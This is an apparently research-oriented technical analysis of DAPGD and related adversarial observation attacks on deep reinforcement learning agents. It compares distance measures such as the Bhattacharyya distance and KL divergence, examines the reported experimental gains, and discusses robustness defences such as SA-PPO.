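The Torchattacks code defaults to two draws per step, which would help only a little here. Duan and colleagues compared DAPGD with seven attacks, including EOTPGD, but they don't say how many draws EOTPGD used.

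Even with unlimited draws, the squared difference is not equivalent to the BD for every policy. Its average is

E(a′ − a)² = (μ′ − μ)² + σ′² + σ²

where μ and σ are the clean mean and standard deviation, and μ′ and σ′ the perturbed ones. This average rises whenever the perturbed distribution becomes wider and falls whenever it becomes narrower. If an attack leaves the mean alone and halves the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.2, the average squared difference falls from 0.32 to 0.20, but the BD rises from 0 to 0.112. An attacker using the squared difference would therefore never choose to make the agent's behaviour more regular unless the same perturbation also moved the mean.

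For a fixed-covariance policy, the two spread terms are constant, so they don't affect the gradient. The attacker can then skip the sampling and maximise (μ′ − μ)² directly. With one action, the gradient of this loss points in the same direction as the BD's. This gradient is also zero at the clean observation, so the attack still needs a random start.

Duan and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for using either sampled actions or the most probable one, but of these, only sampling adds noise. In the example with two readings, an attack on the most probable action, which is the mean, would take the same steps as DAPGD.

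With several actions, the two losses can differ because the BD divides each shift by that action's standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 for the velocity command and 0.1 for the steering command. The attack has so far raised their means by 0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Raising another sensor reading would increase the mean velocity and decrease the mean steering command, both at a rate of 1. For the squared distance between the means, the velocity term is larger (0.2 against 0.1), so the attack raises the reading. For the BD, the terms are 0.2/0.4² = 1.25 for velocity and 0.1/0.1² = 10 for steering, so the attack lowers the reading.

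### Earlier attacks on the whole distribution

Duan and colleagues list several earlier attacks and defences, including the work of Zhang and colleagues, and write that these methods compute their perturbations from sampled actions or from the actions with the highest weights. This is true of Huang and colleagues' attack on Atari agents. It is not true of the MAD attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, five years before DAPGD. The MAD attack maximises

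KL( π(· | o), π(· | o′) )

which compares the two complete action distributions. For a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance, Zhang and colleagues simplify the objective to

(μ(o) − μ(o′))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(o) − μ(o′))

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which is eight times the BD. The MAD attack and DAPGD therefore search for the same perturbation against such a policy.

The two attacks differ in how they move away from the clean observation. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the gradient is zero there, and they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to the gradient at every step. With a per-coordinate budget, the attack then takes the sign of the gradient plus the noise. On the first step there is only noise, so each reading moves up or down at random by a full step. On later steps, both the gradient and the noise affect the direction. DAPGD adds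 noise only once, at the start.

Zhang and colleagues used the same divergence for defence. Their training method penalises the largest KL divergence a permitted perturbation can cause. Finding that maximum requires a similar search. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report a bug in the original code for this search that most later codebases inherited. The defence increases the budget gradually, and early in training, the bug leaves so little noise that the search is close to ordinary gradient ascent from a point where the gradient is zero.

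Andam and colleagues propose power iteration as an alternative. It draws a random direction, moves a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient there, and moves every reading by the full budget according to the gradient's sign. In their comparison, one round of power iteration gave a better estimate of the largest KL divergence than ten steps of SGLD. For the linear steering policy above, one round would find the maximum that DAPGD takes 13 steps to reach. For a more curved policy, several smaller steps might do better.

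*CIVA* gives pseudocode for the MAD attack that starts from a perturbation of exactly zero and follows the sign of the KL gradient, with no added noise. The gradient is zero at that starting point, so the attack as written would return the clean image every time, although rounding errors or randomness inside the agent might produce a nonzero gradient in practice.

Before DAPGD appeared, *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) also used the MAD attack, with SGLD, and added a rule for stopping early. The search ends when a further step barely changes either the observation or the estimated value of the agent's action.

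TPGD, one of Duan and colleagues' baselines, also compares distributions. It is a version of PGD that, according to the Torchattacks documentation, uses a KL loss from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). That paper introduced TRADES, a method for training image classifiers to resist attacks without losing too much accuracy on clean images. According to *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023), TRADES uses PGD to find a perturbed image by maximising a KL loss, then trains the classifier with a penalty on the KL divergence between its predictions for the clean and perturbed images. TPGD does only the search for the perturbed image, not the training.

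Duan and colleagues do not explain how they adapted TPGD from classifiers to continuous actions. If they used the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same fixed covariance, TPGD would differ from DAPGD only in its starting point and settings. Their description of earlier work therefore fits some of the methods they cite, but other methods had compared whole distributions before 2025, and the new element was using the BD to do so.

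### When different measures give the same steps

The choice of measure affects a sign-based attack only if it changes the sign of at least one gradient coordinate. The squared Hellinger distance never does this, for any policy. It equals 1 − exp(−BD), so its gradient is

∇H² = exp(−BD) · ∇BD

The factor exp(−BD) is always positive, so an attack that maximised H² from the same random start would take exactly the same steps as DAPGD, provided the computer could represent the numbers.

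In 32-bit arithmetic, the factor exp(−BD) rounds to zero once the BD exceeds about 104. If the car with two readings had a standard deviation of 0.002, this would happen after three steps, with a mean shift of only 0.07. The H² attack would stop there, while an attack using the formula for the BD would continue to 0.3. Taking the logarithm therefore has a practical advantage, but only for policies with very little randomness. The advantage also depends on computing the BD from its closed formula, because an attack that first computed the overlap and then took its logarithm would have the same rounding problem.

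The KL divergence also gives the same steps as the BD if the covariance is fixed, but the steps may differ if the spread can change. Suppose an attack has moved the mean steering command by 0.1 and widened the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.22, and that one sensor reading affects only the spread. Widening the distribution further increases the BD, but narrowing it increases the KL divergence from the clean distribution to the perturbed one. An attack that maximizes the BD would therefore move this reading in the opposite direction from one that maximizes the KL divergence.

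They can also disagree for softmax policies. Let p and q be the clean and perturbed probabilities, and let m be the distribution obtained by averaging the clean and perturbed scores and applying the softmax. The gradients with respect to the perturbed score of action a are

BD: ½( q(a) − m(a) )

KL: q(a) − p(a)

Both gradients are zero at the clean observation, where p, q and m are identical. In the earlier example, an attack swapped the scores for braking and coasting and left the score for accelerating unchanged. Following either gradient from there would lower the braking score further and raise the coasting score. But the probability of accelerating is 0.090 under both p and q and 0.100 under m, so the KL gradient for accelerating is zero, while the BD gradient is −0.005. If a sensor reading affected only this score, the KL attack would leave it unchanged and DAPGD would move it by a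 full step.

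## What the DAPGD experiments found

Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of robot tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task the car drives to a marked spot, in Circle it drives around a circle, and in Button it has to press whichever of several buttons is highlighted. The agents learned all three tasks with TRPO.

Duan and colleagues compared DAPGD with seven other gradient attacks, including TPGD, which uses a KL loss, and EOTPGD, which averages the gradient over several random draws. Every attack had a perturbation budget of 0.1 and ran for either 50 or 100 iterations. The researchers measured the reward under each attack over 1,000 episodes in three runs. They then repeated the comparison on agents that had been through adversarial training, in which PGD perturbs the agent's observations while it trains.

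Safety Gymnasium also records a cost for unsafe events, such as hitting a hazard. The main results use only the reward, so they don't show whether an attack made the car more dangerous or just less successful.

### Rewards without a defence

DAPGD left the agent with a lower reward than any other attack on all three tasks. TPGD came second each time.

| Task | No attack | TPGD | DAPGD | Drop under TPGD | Drop under DAPGD |
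|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.04 | 20.34 | 19.97 | 5.70 | 6.07 |
| Circle | 42.14 | 33.75 | 33.35 | 8.39 | 8.79 |
| Button | 9.15 | 6.55 | 5.38 | 2.60 | 3.77 |

DAPGD reduced the reward by 23 per cent on Goal and 21 per cent on Circle, close to TPGD's 22 and 20 per cent. The gap was large only on Button, where DAPGD reduced the reward by 41 per cent and TPGD by 28 per cent.

One would expect a near tie if the agents had a fixed covariance and TPGD used the KL divergence between the two normal distributions. But TPGD may have worked quite differently, because the usual code for it, written for image classifiers, passes the network's outputs through a softmax. If that code were applied unchanged to the mean velocity and steering commands, the softmax would depend only on the difference between them, so a perturbation that raised both by the same amount would leave the loss at zero.

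### Where the 22 per cent comes from

In the abstract, Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD achieves "an average 22.03% higher reward drop compared to the best baseline". The percentage is relative to the baseline's drop, not to the agent's reward. On Goal, for example, DAPGD's drop of 6.07 is 6.5 per cent larger than TPGD's drop of 5.70.

The paper does not show its calculation, but this reconstruction closely matches the published numbers. Without a defence, DAPGD's drop exceeds TPGD's by 6.5 per cent on Goal, 4.8 per cent on Circle and about 45 per cent on Button. These average 18.7 or 18.8 per cent, depending on rounding, compared with the published 18.67. After adversarial training, DAPGD's advantages over the best rival are 49.1, 5.6 and 21.4 per cent, and their average matches the published 25.38 per cent to within rounding. The mean of 18.67 and 25.38 is 22.03.

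Half of the six advantages in this average are below 7 per cent, and the median is about 14 per cent. When the agent has no defence, Button accounts for most of the average, partly because its rewards are so small that a modest change is a large percentage. If DAPGD had left the agent with a reward of 5.68 on Button instead of 5.38, the advantage there would have been 33 per cent, and the average over the three tasks would have fallen to about 15 per cent.

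Without a defence, DAPGD's extra damage is 1.4% of the unattacked reward on Goal, 0.9% on Circle and 12.8% on Button, or about 5% on average. Both ways of averaging are valid, but this one is more relevant to someone worried about the car.

Another problem with the figures after adversarial training is that Duan and colleagues give no unattacked reward for the defended agents. The reconstruction works only if the drops are measured from the reward under PGD, which makes the ratios larger than measuring from the unattacked reward would. Suppose a defended agent earned 25 without an attack, 22 under PGD, 21 under the best rival attack and 20.5 under DAPGD (invented numbers). Measured from the PGD reward, the drops are 1 and 1.5, so DAPGD's is 50 per cent larger. Measured from the unattacked reward, they are 4 and 4.5, so DAPGD's is 12.5 per cent larger.

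The same would happen with any defended agent if PGD still lowered its reward. The 25.38 per cent is therefore probably higher than it would be if it were calculated in the same way as the 18.67 per cent, and the headline figure averages two numbers that are not on the same scale. Without the missing reward, we also can't tell whether the defence made the car worse at its task when it wasn't under attack.

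### The spread between runs

The tables give a ± value with each reward, but Duan and colleagues don't define it. It could be a standard deviation or a standard error, calculated over either the three runs or the individual episodes.

Whether the close results are statistically significant depends on how the ± value is defined. DAPGD and TPGD differ by 0.37 on Goal. If the ± value is the standard deviation between three runs, this difference is significant at the 5 per cent level in an ordinary t-test only if the standard deviation is below about 0.16. If it is the standard deviation between 1,000 independent episodes, the limit is about 4.2. The two limits are 0.18 and 4.6 for Circle. For Button they are 0.52 and 13, about three times as high as for the other two tasks.

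If all three runs attacked the same trained agent, even a very small spread would show only that the attack reliably does this much damage to that agent. Another agent, trained the same way from a different random start, might respond differently.

### Fifty iterations or a hundred

The rewards above come from whichever iteration count did more damage on each task. This is reasonable for measuring how badly an agent can do, because a real attacker would also keep the more damaging setting, but it makes the comparison between losses less controlled.

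Choosing the lower of two noisy results makes an attack look slightly stronger than it is. If the two counts were equally good and each result had a standard error of 0.2, the lower one would be about 0.11 below the true value on average. However, the rivals' results were chosen the same way, and the best rival was also picked from seven attacks. Overall, the selection probably favours the rivals, and it can't by itself explain why DAPGD came first.

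The number of steps can still change which attack ranks higher. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked a simulated four-legged robot called Aliengo. With 10 steps, TPGD cut the robot's reward by 23.4 per cent and PGD cut it by 22.0 per cent. With 20 steps, TPGD cut it by 22.0 per cent and PGD by 25.5 per cent.

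### Four distances on one task

Duan and colleagues tested the Bhattacharyya distance (BD) most directly by keeping the attack the same and replacing its loss with the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The attack did the most damage with the BD. They show this comparison only for Button, and only in a figure. DAPGD's lead over TPGD was also unusually large on Button, so that task may not be typical.

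This result is hard to explain if the agents had a fixed covariance. The BD, the KL divergence and the Jensen-Shannon divergence should then have produced the same attack from the same random start. The Wasserstein distance could have led to different steps, but only if the velocity and steering commands had different standard deviations.

It is unknown whether the covariance was fixed, because Duan and colleagues do not describe its form, name their training library or link to any code. OpenAI's version of TRPO produces fixed-covariance policies, but TRPO also works with a covariance that the network computes from each observation.

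If the spread did depend on the observation, the BD and the KL divergence could have pushed some sensor readings in opposite directions, and the figure would show a real difference between the two measures. That difference would still apply only to policies whose spread depends on the observation.

Another possibility is chance. The attack draws new noise at every time step, which can determine whether the attack pushes the car left or right. The agent may sample its actions, and the buttons may be in different places in different episodes. Two runs of the same attack would therefore give somewhat different rewards.

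The versions may also have computed their losses in different ways. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has no simple formula for normal distributions, so an attacker has to estimate or approximate it. The KL divergence has one, but many programs estimate it from sampled actions instead. In the steering example, with the mean shifted by 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, an estimate from one action drawn from the clean distribution gives the gradient the correct sign only 69 per cent of the time, while the formula always does. Comparing an exact BD with a sampled KL divergence would therefore mostly measure the effect of sampling.

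Finally, the four versions may have had different settings, such as the number of iterations or the size of the random start.

Someone with access to the trained agents could narrow this down quickly by checking the policy's standard deviations after several very different observations. If they don't change, the covariance is almost certainly fixed. In that case, running the BD and KL versions from the same starting noise should produce the same perturbed observations, and any mismatch would suggest that the cause is in the code or the settings.

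### The attacks left out

The seven rivals do not include some of the attacks that would reveal most about why DAPGD works.

The simplest comparison missing from the experiments is an attack that maximises the squared distance between the clean and perturbed mean actions. Like DAPGD, this attack does not depend on sampled actions. If it did as much damage as DAPGD, DAPGD's benefit would come from avoiding sampling noise rather than from the BD.

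Duan and colleagues also left out the MAD attack, although they cite the paper in which Zhang and colleagues introduced it. MAD would have been a better comparison than TPGD because it was designed for policies, while TPGD had to be adapted from image classification. If the agents had a fixed covariance, a large difference in reward between MAD and DAPGD would have suggested that something other than the choice of distance mattered.

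Like DAPGD, both of these attacks are designed to change the agent's actions. Other attacks target the reward more directly. Some use a critic, a network that estimates the agent's expected return, to find perturbations that lead to actions with low estimates. One of these, the Robust Sarsa attack, did far more damage than MAD to a simulated walker. Without an attack of this type, the experiments cannot show how close DAPGD comes to the most damage possible within a budget of 0.1.

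Learned attacks train the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the victim's losses. One of these, PA-AD, dates from 2022, so it was available for comparison. It trains an attacker to choose the direction in which the policy should change, then uses gradients to find a perturbation that produces that change.

### The four-legged robots

Two papers from March 2025 each share at least eight of the DAPGD paper's ten authors. Both cite that paper, but neither tests DAPGD, so they do not extend its results. Both do test TPGD, the attack that came closest to DAPGD on the car tasks.

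In the first, Zhang and colleagues present a learned attack called STAR and test it on Aliengo and a second four-legged robot, ANYmal. Both robots learned to run forwards with PPO. Their policies receive 34 sensor readings and control 12 joints, and an episode lasts up to 400 steps, or four seconds. The budget was 0.025 for Aliengo and 0.1 for ANYmal. The table shows how much of the reward each attack removed, averaged over 20 episodes. DI²-FGSM is a gradient attack that randomly transforms the input before computing each gradient.

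| Attack | Aliengo, 10 steps | Aliengo, 20 steps | ANYmal, 10 steps | ANYmal, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 22.0% | 25.5% | 35.7% | 35.8% |
| TPGD | 23.4% | 22.0% | 33.2% | 33.5% |
| EOTPGD | 25.0% | 27.2% | 36.2% | 37.2% |
| DI²-FGSM | 23.7% | 28.4% | 37.8% | 38.2% |

Random noise reduced the robots' reward by less than 1.5 per cent, so all four attacks clearly work. But TPGD, the best rival on every car task, did less damage than EOTPGD and DI²-FGSM in every column, and less than PGD in all but the first. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. With 20 steps, TPGD and DI²-FGSM differ by about 2.8 standard errors on Aliengo and 3.4 on ANYmal, but TPGD and PGD differ by less than two on both robots.

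The step size makes TPGD's weak result more surprising. In these tests each step was the budget divided by the number of steps, so a reading reaches its limit only if every step goes the same way. Two wrong steps out of ten leave it at 60 per cent of the limit. This rule should hurt attacks that rely on sampled actions more than an attack that compares whole distributions, because sampling produces more wrong steps. (DAPGD's own steps were large enough for a reading to reach the limit in 13, which left many to spare.)

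One possible explanation is that the robots' policies had little randomness, so sampling added little noise and TPGD lost its main advantage. Zhang and colleagues do not report the policies' standard deviations. They describe TPGD only as PGD with a KL loss, so it is also unclear whether TPGD compared the actual distributions of the joint commands. Using a KL loss did not guarantee a stronger attack on these robots, and without a DAPGD result, it is unknown whether the BD would have done better.

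STAR reduced the reward by 33.9 per cent on Aliengo and 45.4 per cent on ANYmal, more than any of the gradient attacks. It trains a network to select which sensor readings to change most, and most of its perturbations affected the robots' body orientation and front legs. DAPGD instead pushes every reading that affects the action distribution towards its limit, whether or not the resulting change in action reduces the agent's reward.

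The second paper, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025), tests a related learned attack, AGMR, on ANYmal over flat ground, hills and obstacles, with a budget of 0.125. The robot earned less reward under TPGD than under PGD on flat ground and among obstacles, but more on the hills. However, there were only ten episodes for each combination, and none of the three differences is larger than one standard error. Among the obstacles, for example, the average reward under TPGD was 0.590, with a standard deviation of 0.468. Two of those ten episodes ended in a fall, and another fall or two could have changed the average considerably.

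The robot's average reward was lowest under AGMR on all three terrains, but AGMR's results varied just as much. On flat ground, the robot averaged 0.623 under AGMR and 0.777 under the best gradient attack, a difference of only about 1.3 standard errors.

### No repeat of the car tests

No one appears to have published a repeat of the original comparison on the Safety Gymnasium car. The only later test of DAPGD seems to be in *CIVA*, which attacks agents that choose their actions from the internal state of a learned world model. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), updated after DAPGD came out, credits the attack with more consistent perturbations in continuous action spaces. It cites Duan and colleagues for this claim, so the claim is not independent evidence.

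Part of the difficulty is that researchers build their own agents, attacks and tests. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), image classification has standard collections of attacks and common rankings of defences, but adversarial reinforcement learning has no widely adopted equivalent. The paper offers a library in which the policy, attack, defence and measure of success are separate parts. An evaluator could use a set-up like this to replace the BD with the KL divergence, while keeping the agent, starting noise and iteration count the same, and see whether the reward changes.

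## Whether a larger distance means a larger loss of reward

DAPGD changes an agent's action distribution as much as possible, but the attacker cares about the agent's return. A theorem from 2020 shows that if no permitted perturbation can change the action distribution much, the agent can lose only a limited amount of return. The theorem does not imply that a large change causes a large loss, and some large changes cause none.

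### An upper limit on the loss

Zhang and colleagues proved the theorem in the paper that introduced the MAD attack. Let V(s) be the return that an agent can expect from state s without an attack, and V′(s) its expected return under the worst permitted attack. In every state,

V(s) − V′(s) ≤ C · TVmax

where TVmax is the largest total variation distance that any permitted perturbation can cause in any state. The constant is

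C = 2R · ( 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² )

where γ is the discount factor and R is the size of the largest reward or penalty for a single step. The BD gives a similar limit, because TV ≤ √(1 − BC²). If no permitted perturbation raises the BD above b, then TVmax is at most √(1 − exp(−2b)).

With a discount factor of 0.99, which Duan and colleagues used, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900 and C is about 19,800R. If the shift in the running example, which has a TV of 0.197, is the largest that any perturbation can cause, the theorem limits the loss to about 3,900R. But the discounted rewards of an episode always add up to between −100R and 100R, so no attack could reduce the agent's total by more than 200R. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if TVmax is below about 0.01. For the steering policy, this requires that no attack can shift the mean command by more than 0.005.

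The constant is so large because the theorem covers every environment, including those where one mistake does permanent damage. Suppose a car earns 1 per step while it drives and loses 1 at every step after a crash. Without an attack it never crashes, and its expected return is 100. If an attack adds a 1 per cent chance of crashing at each step, the TV is only 0.01, but the expected return falls to about 0.5. This loss of 99.5 is half of the theorem's limit of 198, so nobody could tighten the limit much without knowing something about the environment. The BD in this example is 0.005, which is compatible with a TV of up to 0.1, so the limit from the BD is 1,980, ten times looser.

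TVmax is also hard to find. A gradient attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the largest distance that DAPGD finds is a lower bound on the true maximum. Putting it into the theorem doesn't give a valid upper bound on the loss.

### Penalising the distance during training

The theorem is more useful as a guide to training, because an agent whose actions barely respond to small perturbations cannot lose much. Zhang and colleagues used it to design SA-PPO, a version of the PPO training algorithm with an extra penalty. For a fixed-covariance policy, the penalty for one observation o is

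max ½ (μ(o′) − μ(o))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(o′) − μ(o))

where the maximum is over all permitted perturbations o′. This is the largest KL divergence that an attack can cause, or four times the largest BD. Training adds up the penalties over the observations it collects and multiplies the sum by a weight κ, which sets how much robustness counts against reward.

The earlier car with two sensor readings had a mean steering command of 2x − y, and an attack could shift that mean by up to 0.3. The car's penalty is therefore 4 × 0.281, or 1.125. If training halved both coefficients, the largest shift would be 0.15 and the penalty would be 0.281.

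Zhang and colleagues either estimate the maximum with SGLD (the noisy gradient search from the MAD attack) or bound it with a convex relaxation. SGLD may miss the worst perturbation. The relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear functions with simpler shapes that enclose them, which gives an upper limit on the true maximum, and training reduces that limit.

The table compares ordinary PPO with the SGLD version of SA-PPO on three simulated robots. The reward under attack is the lowest average from five attacks.

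| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The penalty helped on every robot, and on Humanoid it removed most of the damage. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents of each kind per robot, and most of the SA-PPO agents did better under attack than the PPO agents. This is good evidence that reducing the distance can protect an agent. But on Walker2d, as with the undefended agent, the MAD attack reduced the SA-PPO agent's reward by only 3 per cent, while the strongest attack halved it. That attack combined MAD with value estimates.

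The penalty can also reduce the reward an agent earns when it isn't under attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, found that SA-PPO reduced this reward from 7,117 to 3,632 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On Hopper, the largest penalty weight they tried reduced it to 1,436, compared with 3,705 at a better setting. In the extreme case, an agent that ignores its observations has a distance of zero and is immune to observation attacks, but it can't respond to the road.

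Some tasks also require different actions in neighbouring states. The 2021 paper gives the example of an agent on a grid with a goal and several traps. The attacker can shift the agent's observed position by one cell, which is enough to send it into a trap repeatedly. The agent uses an exact table of actions instead of a neural network, so there are no network errors to smooth out. An agent with a memory of its past observations and actions can avoid almost all of the damage.

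To train such agents, Zhang and colleagues alternated between improving the agent and improving a second network that attacks it, and gave the agent a memory. Combined with the distance penalty, this method gave the highest reward under attack on all four robots they tested. HalfCheetah earned 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the worst one. With the penalty alone, it earned 3,632 and 3,028.

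A later defence reduces the distance by changing the observation. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, replace each sensor reading with the nearest of a few stored values. If a perturbation doesn't change which value is nearest, the agent receives the same input as it would without the attack, and the BD is zero. Using fewer stored values removes more perturbations but also more detail.

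This defence can enlarge a perturbation near a boundary between stored values. If the stored values are 0.2 and 0.6, a perturbation of 0.1 can move a reading from 0.45 to 0.35, and the agent then receives 0.2 instead of 0.6. Luu and colleagues derive a limit on the loss similar to the one from 2020. Both limits depend on the worst state, so one possible reading near a boundary is enough to keep the new limit high.

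### What each action is worth

The BD cannot predict the loss by itself because it leaves out the value of the actions. The action value Q(s, a) is the return that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues without an attack. If the attacker interferes at just one time step, the expected loss is

Σ ( p(a) − q(a) ) · Q(s, a)

where p and q are the clean and perturbed action distributions. For an attack on every step, the total loss is the discounted sum of these terms over the states that the attacked agent visits, a result known as the performance difference lemma. The BD is a function of p and q alone.

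Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, both routes are equally good, and its policy chooses each with probability 0.5. A perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 has a BD of 0.112, but the expected return does not change because Q is the same for both routes. A second perturbation leaves the two routes equally likely but introduces a 1 per cent chance of a crash that would reduce the return by 100. The expected loss is 1, but the BD is only 0.005. An attacker who maximises the BD would choose the first perturbation, which is harmless, because its BD is 22 times as large.

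Duan and colleagues treat the existence of several good routes as a reason to compare whole distributions. It is also a reason to doubt that a larger distance means a larger loss of reward, since two policies can take different routes that are both good.

The BD can also be large when clipping leaves the car's steering almost unchanged. Many simulators accept a steering command from a normal distribution and clip it to the range from −1 to 1. If an attack moves the mean from 1.5 to 3.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the BD is 7.03, more than 200 times its value in the running example. But 99.4 per cent of the clean commands and practically all of the perturbed ones are above 1, so the car almost always steers fully to the right with or without the attack. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing the clipped commands, which are the ones the car carries out. The BD between them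 is only about 0.003.

An attack may not change a greedy agent's action. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions, and the attack changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.55 and 0.45. The BD is 0.088, but the agent still takes the first action. If the probabilities instead change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the agent switches to the second action, although the BD is only 0.0002.

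Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, raised the same objection to attacks that maximise the straight-line distance between two lists of action probabilities. They proposed this measure instead:

highest perturbed probability of any other action − perturbed probability of the original action

If the result is positive, a greedy agent has certainly changed its action. In the two examples it is −0.10 and 0.02, so it is positive only in the one that matters. Qu and colleagues argue that a changed action leads to a lower return, but this follows only if the original action was strictly better than the new one. A greedy car that switched between two equally good routes would get the same return.

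There are also situations in which the BD does predict the loss. Suppose the best steering command is the policy's mean, and the value of a command falls by k times the square of its distance from that mean. For a fixed-covariance policy, shifting the mean by δ at one time step then costs the agent

kδ² = 8kσ² · BD

The loss is exactly proportional to the BD in this state, but k depends on the road. The shift of 0.1 in the running example reduces the reward by 0.1 if k is 10, as it might be on a wide road, and by 10 if k is 1,000, as it might be on a narrow bridge. The BD is 0.031 in both cases. The formula is also correct only if errors to the left and right are equally bad, which they aren't if there is a wall on only one side.

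### A test on agents that plan from images

*CIVA*, a preprint from August 2026, compares distance and damage for six attacks on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and summarises past images in an internal state. One network uses this state to choose actions, and another, the critic, uses it to estimate the future return. The tasks were Walker (making a two-legged robot walk), the video game Pong, and Crafter (a survival game that rewards achievements). Each attack started 200 steps into an episode of at most 1,000 steps and could change every colour value in the image by up to 24 levels out of 255.

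The preprint's own attack, also called CIVA, is designed to lower the critic's estimate. Before the test, it collects 600 perturbations that do this and extracts the 32 directions that best summarise them. During the test, it searches only along these directions and smooths the perturbation from one frame to the next. The preprint compares it with attacks including MAD, DAPGD and UAP-RL, which applies one fixed perturbation to every frame.

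The table gives the percentage drop in reward and the average KL divergence between the clean and attacked action distributions.

| Attack | Walker drop | Walker KL | Pong drop | Pong KL | Crafter drop | Crafter KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 1.8% | 0.753 | 66.7% | 0.155 | 19.8% | 1.837 |
| UAP-RL | 23.3% | 1.000 | 14.3% | 0.098 | 29.7% | 0.310 |
| PA-AD | 17.4% | 1.350 | 19.0% | 0.069 | 19.8% | 0.913 |
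| Illusory | 16.5% | 1.018 | 23.8% | 0.138 | 19.8% | 1.562 |
| DAPGD | 18.8% | 0.775 | 9.5% | 0.080 | 9.9% | 1.960 |
| CIVA | 26.1% | 1.130 | 85.7% | 0.184 | 29.7% | 0.326 |

On Pong, the attacks with a larger KL divergence tended to do more damage. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.83, where 1 would mean that the attacks are in the same order in both. On Walker the correlation is 0.37, and PA-AD had the largest KL divergence but came fourth in damage. On Crafter the order is almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.93. DAPGD changed the action distribution more than any other attack there and did the least damage.

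Variants of CIVA on Walker give a cleaner comparison because they share most of their code. One variant replaced the critic's estimate with the model's prediction of the immediate reward. Its KL divergence was 1.054, close to the full attack's 1.130, but it reduced the reward by only 4.8 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the full attack. Another variant dropped the smoothing, which lowered the KL divergence to 0.798 but left the loss of reward almost unchanged at 26.8 per cent.

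The results do not show that a critic is always a better guide than a distance. A third variant followed the critic but, like DAPGD, searched all the pixels separately in each frame. It reduced Walker's reward by 12.6 per cent, less than DAPGD's 18.8 per cent. Much of CIVA's advantage therefore comes from its 32 directions.

The exact figures may also be unreliable. The preprint describes each result as the average of five seeds with one episode each, but doesn't report how much the results varied between seeds. All seven average scores in Pong, including the one without an attack, are whole numbers. An average of five Pong scores would usually include a decimal such as .2 or .6. If these endings were random, the six scores under attack would all be whole numbers only about once in 16,000 times. On Crafter, every average ends in .10. Each figure may come from a single episode or from five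 identical ones.

MAD maximises the same KL divergence that the table reports, but on Walker it reached the lowest value of any attack, below even UAP-RL with its fixed perturbation. DAPGD had the second-lowest value. The attacks led the robot into different states, which could explain part of MAD's low value, but its search probably also stopped well short of the maximum.

The starting point may be the cause. The preprint's pseudocode for DAPGD has the same fault as its pseudocode for MAD, in that it begins with a perturbation of exactly zero, where the gradient is also zero. The images did change (the similarity score between clean and attacked Walker frames was 0.501 for DAPGD, where 1 means identical), so the runs must have left the starting point, but the preprint does not explain how. These results are therefore weak evidence about how much damage a well-run DAPGD attack would do.

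### Attacks that aim at the return

An attacker with a good estimate of the action values can use it directly, usually by searching for the perturbed observation o′ that minimises Q(s, π(o′)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent takes after seeing o′. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that an earlier attack had evaluated this action in the perturbed state instead, and that correcting the error made the attack more successful.

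PPO and TRPO agents usually have a critic that estimates only V, the value of a state. Zhang and colleagues point out that minimising V(o′), the estimate for an altered observation o′, is the wrong target for an attacker. For example, a false reading that suggests a collision might greatly lower the critic's estimate, but if the car responds by slowing down slightly, it loses almost no reward. The loss in CIVA has the same weakness, because it minimises the critic's estimate after the altered image.

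The Robust Sarsa attack avoids the problem by training a new estimate of Q from the agent's own episodes. An ordinary estimate may change sharply with a tiny change in the action, and a gradient attack would exploit such errors instead of finding actions that are actually bad. The training therefore penalises large differences in estimated value between nearby actions.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. At each step, the attacking network sees the true state and outputs a perturbation within the budget. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. As long as the agent's policy stays fixed, the agent is part of the attacker's environment, so finding the worst attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker can also plan ahead, accepting a harmless action now if it brings the agent closer to a trap.

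The table shows the average reward of undefended PPO agents under four attacks. The first uses the agent's own critic.

| Robot | No attack | Own critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

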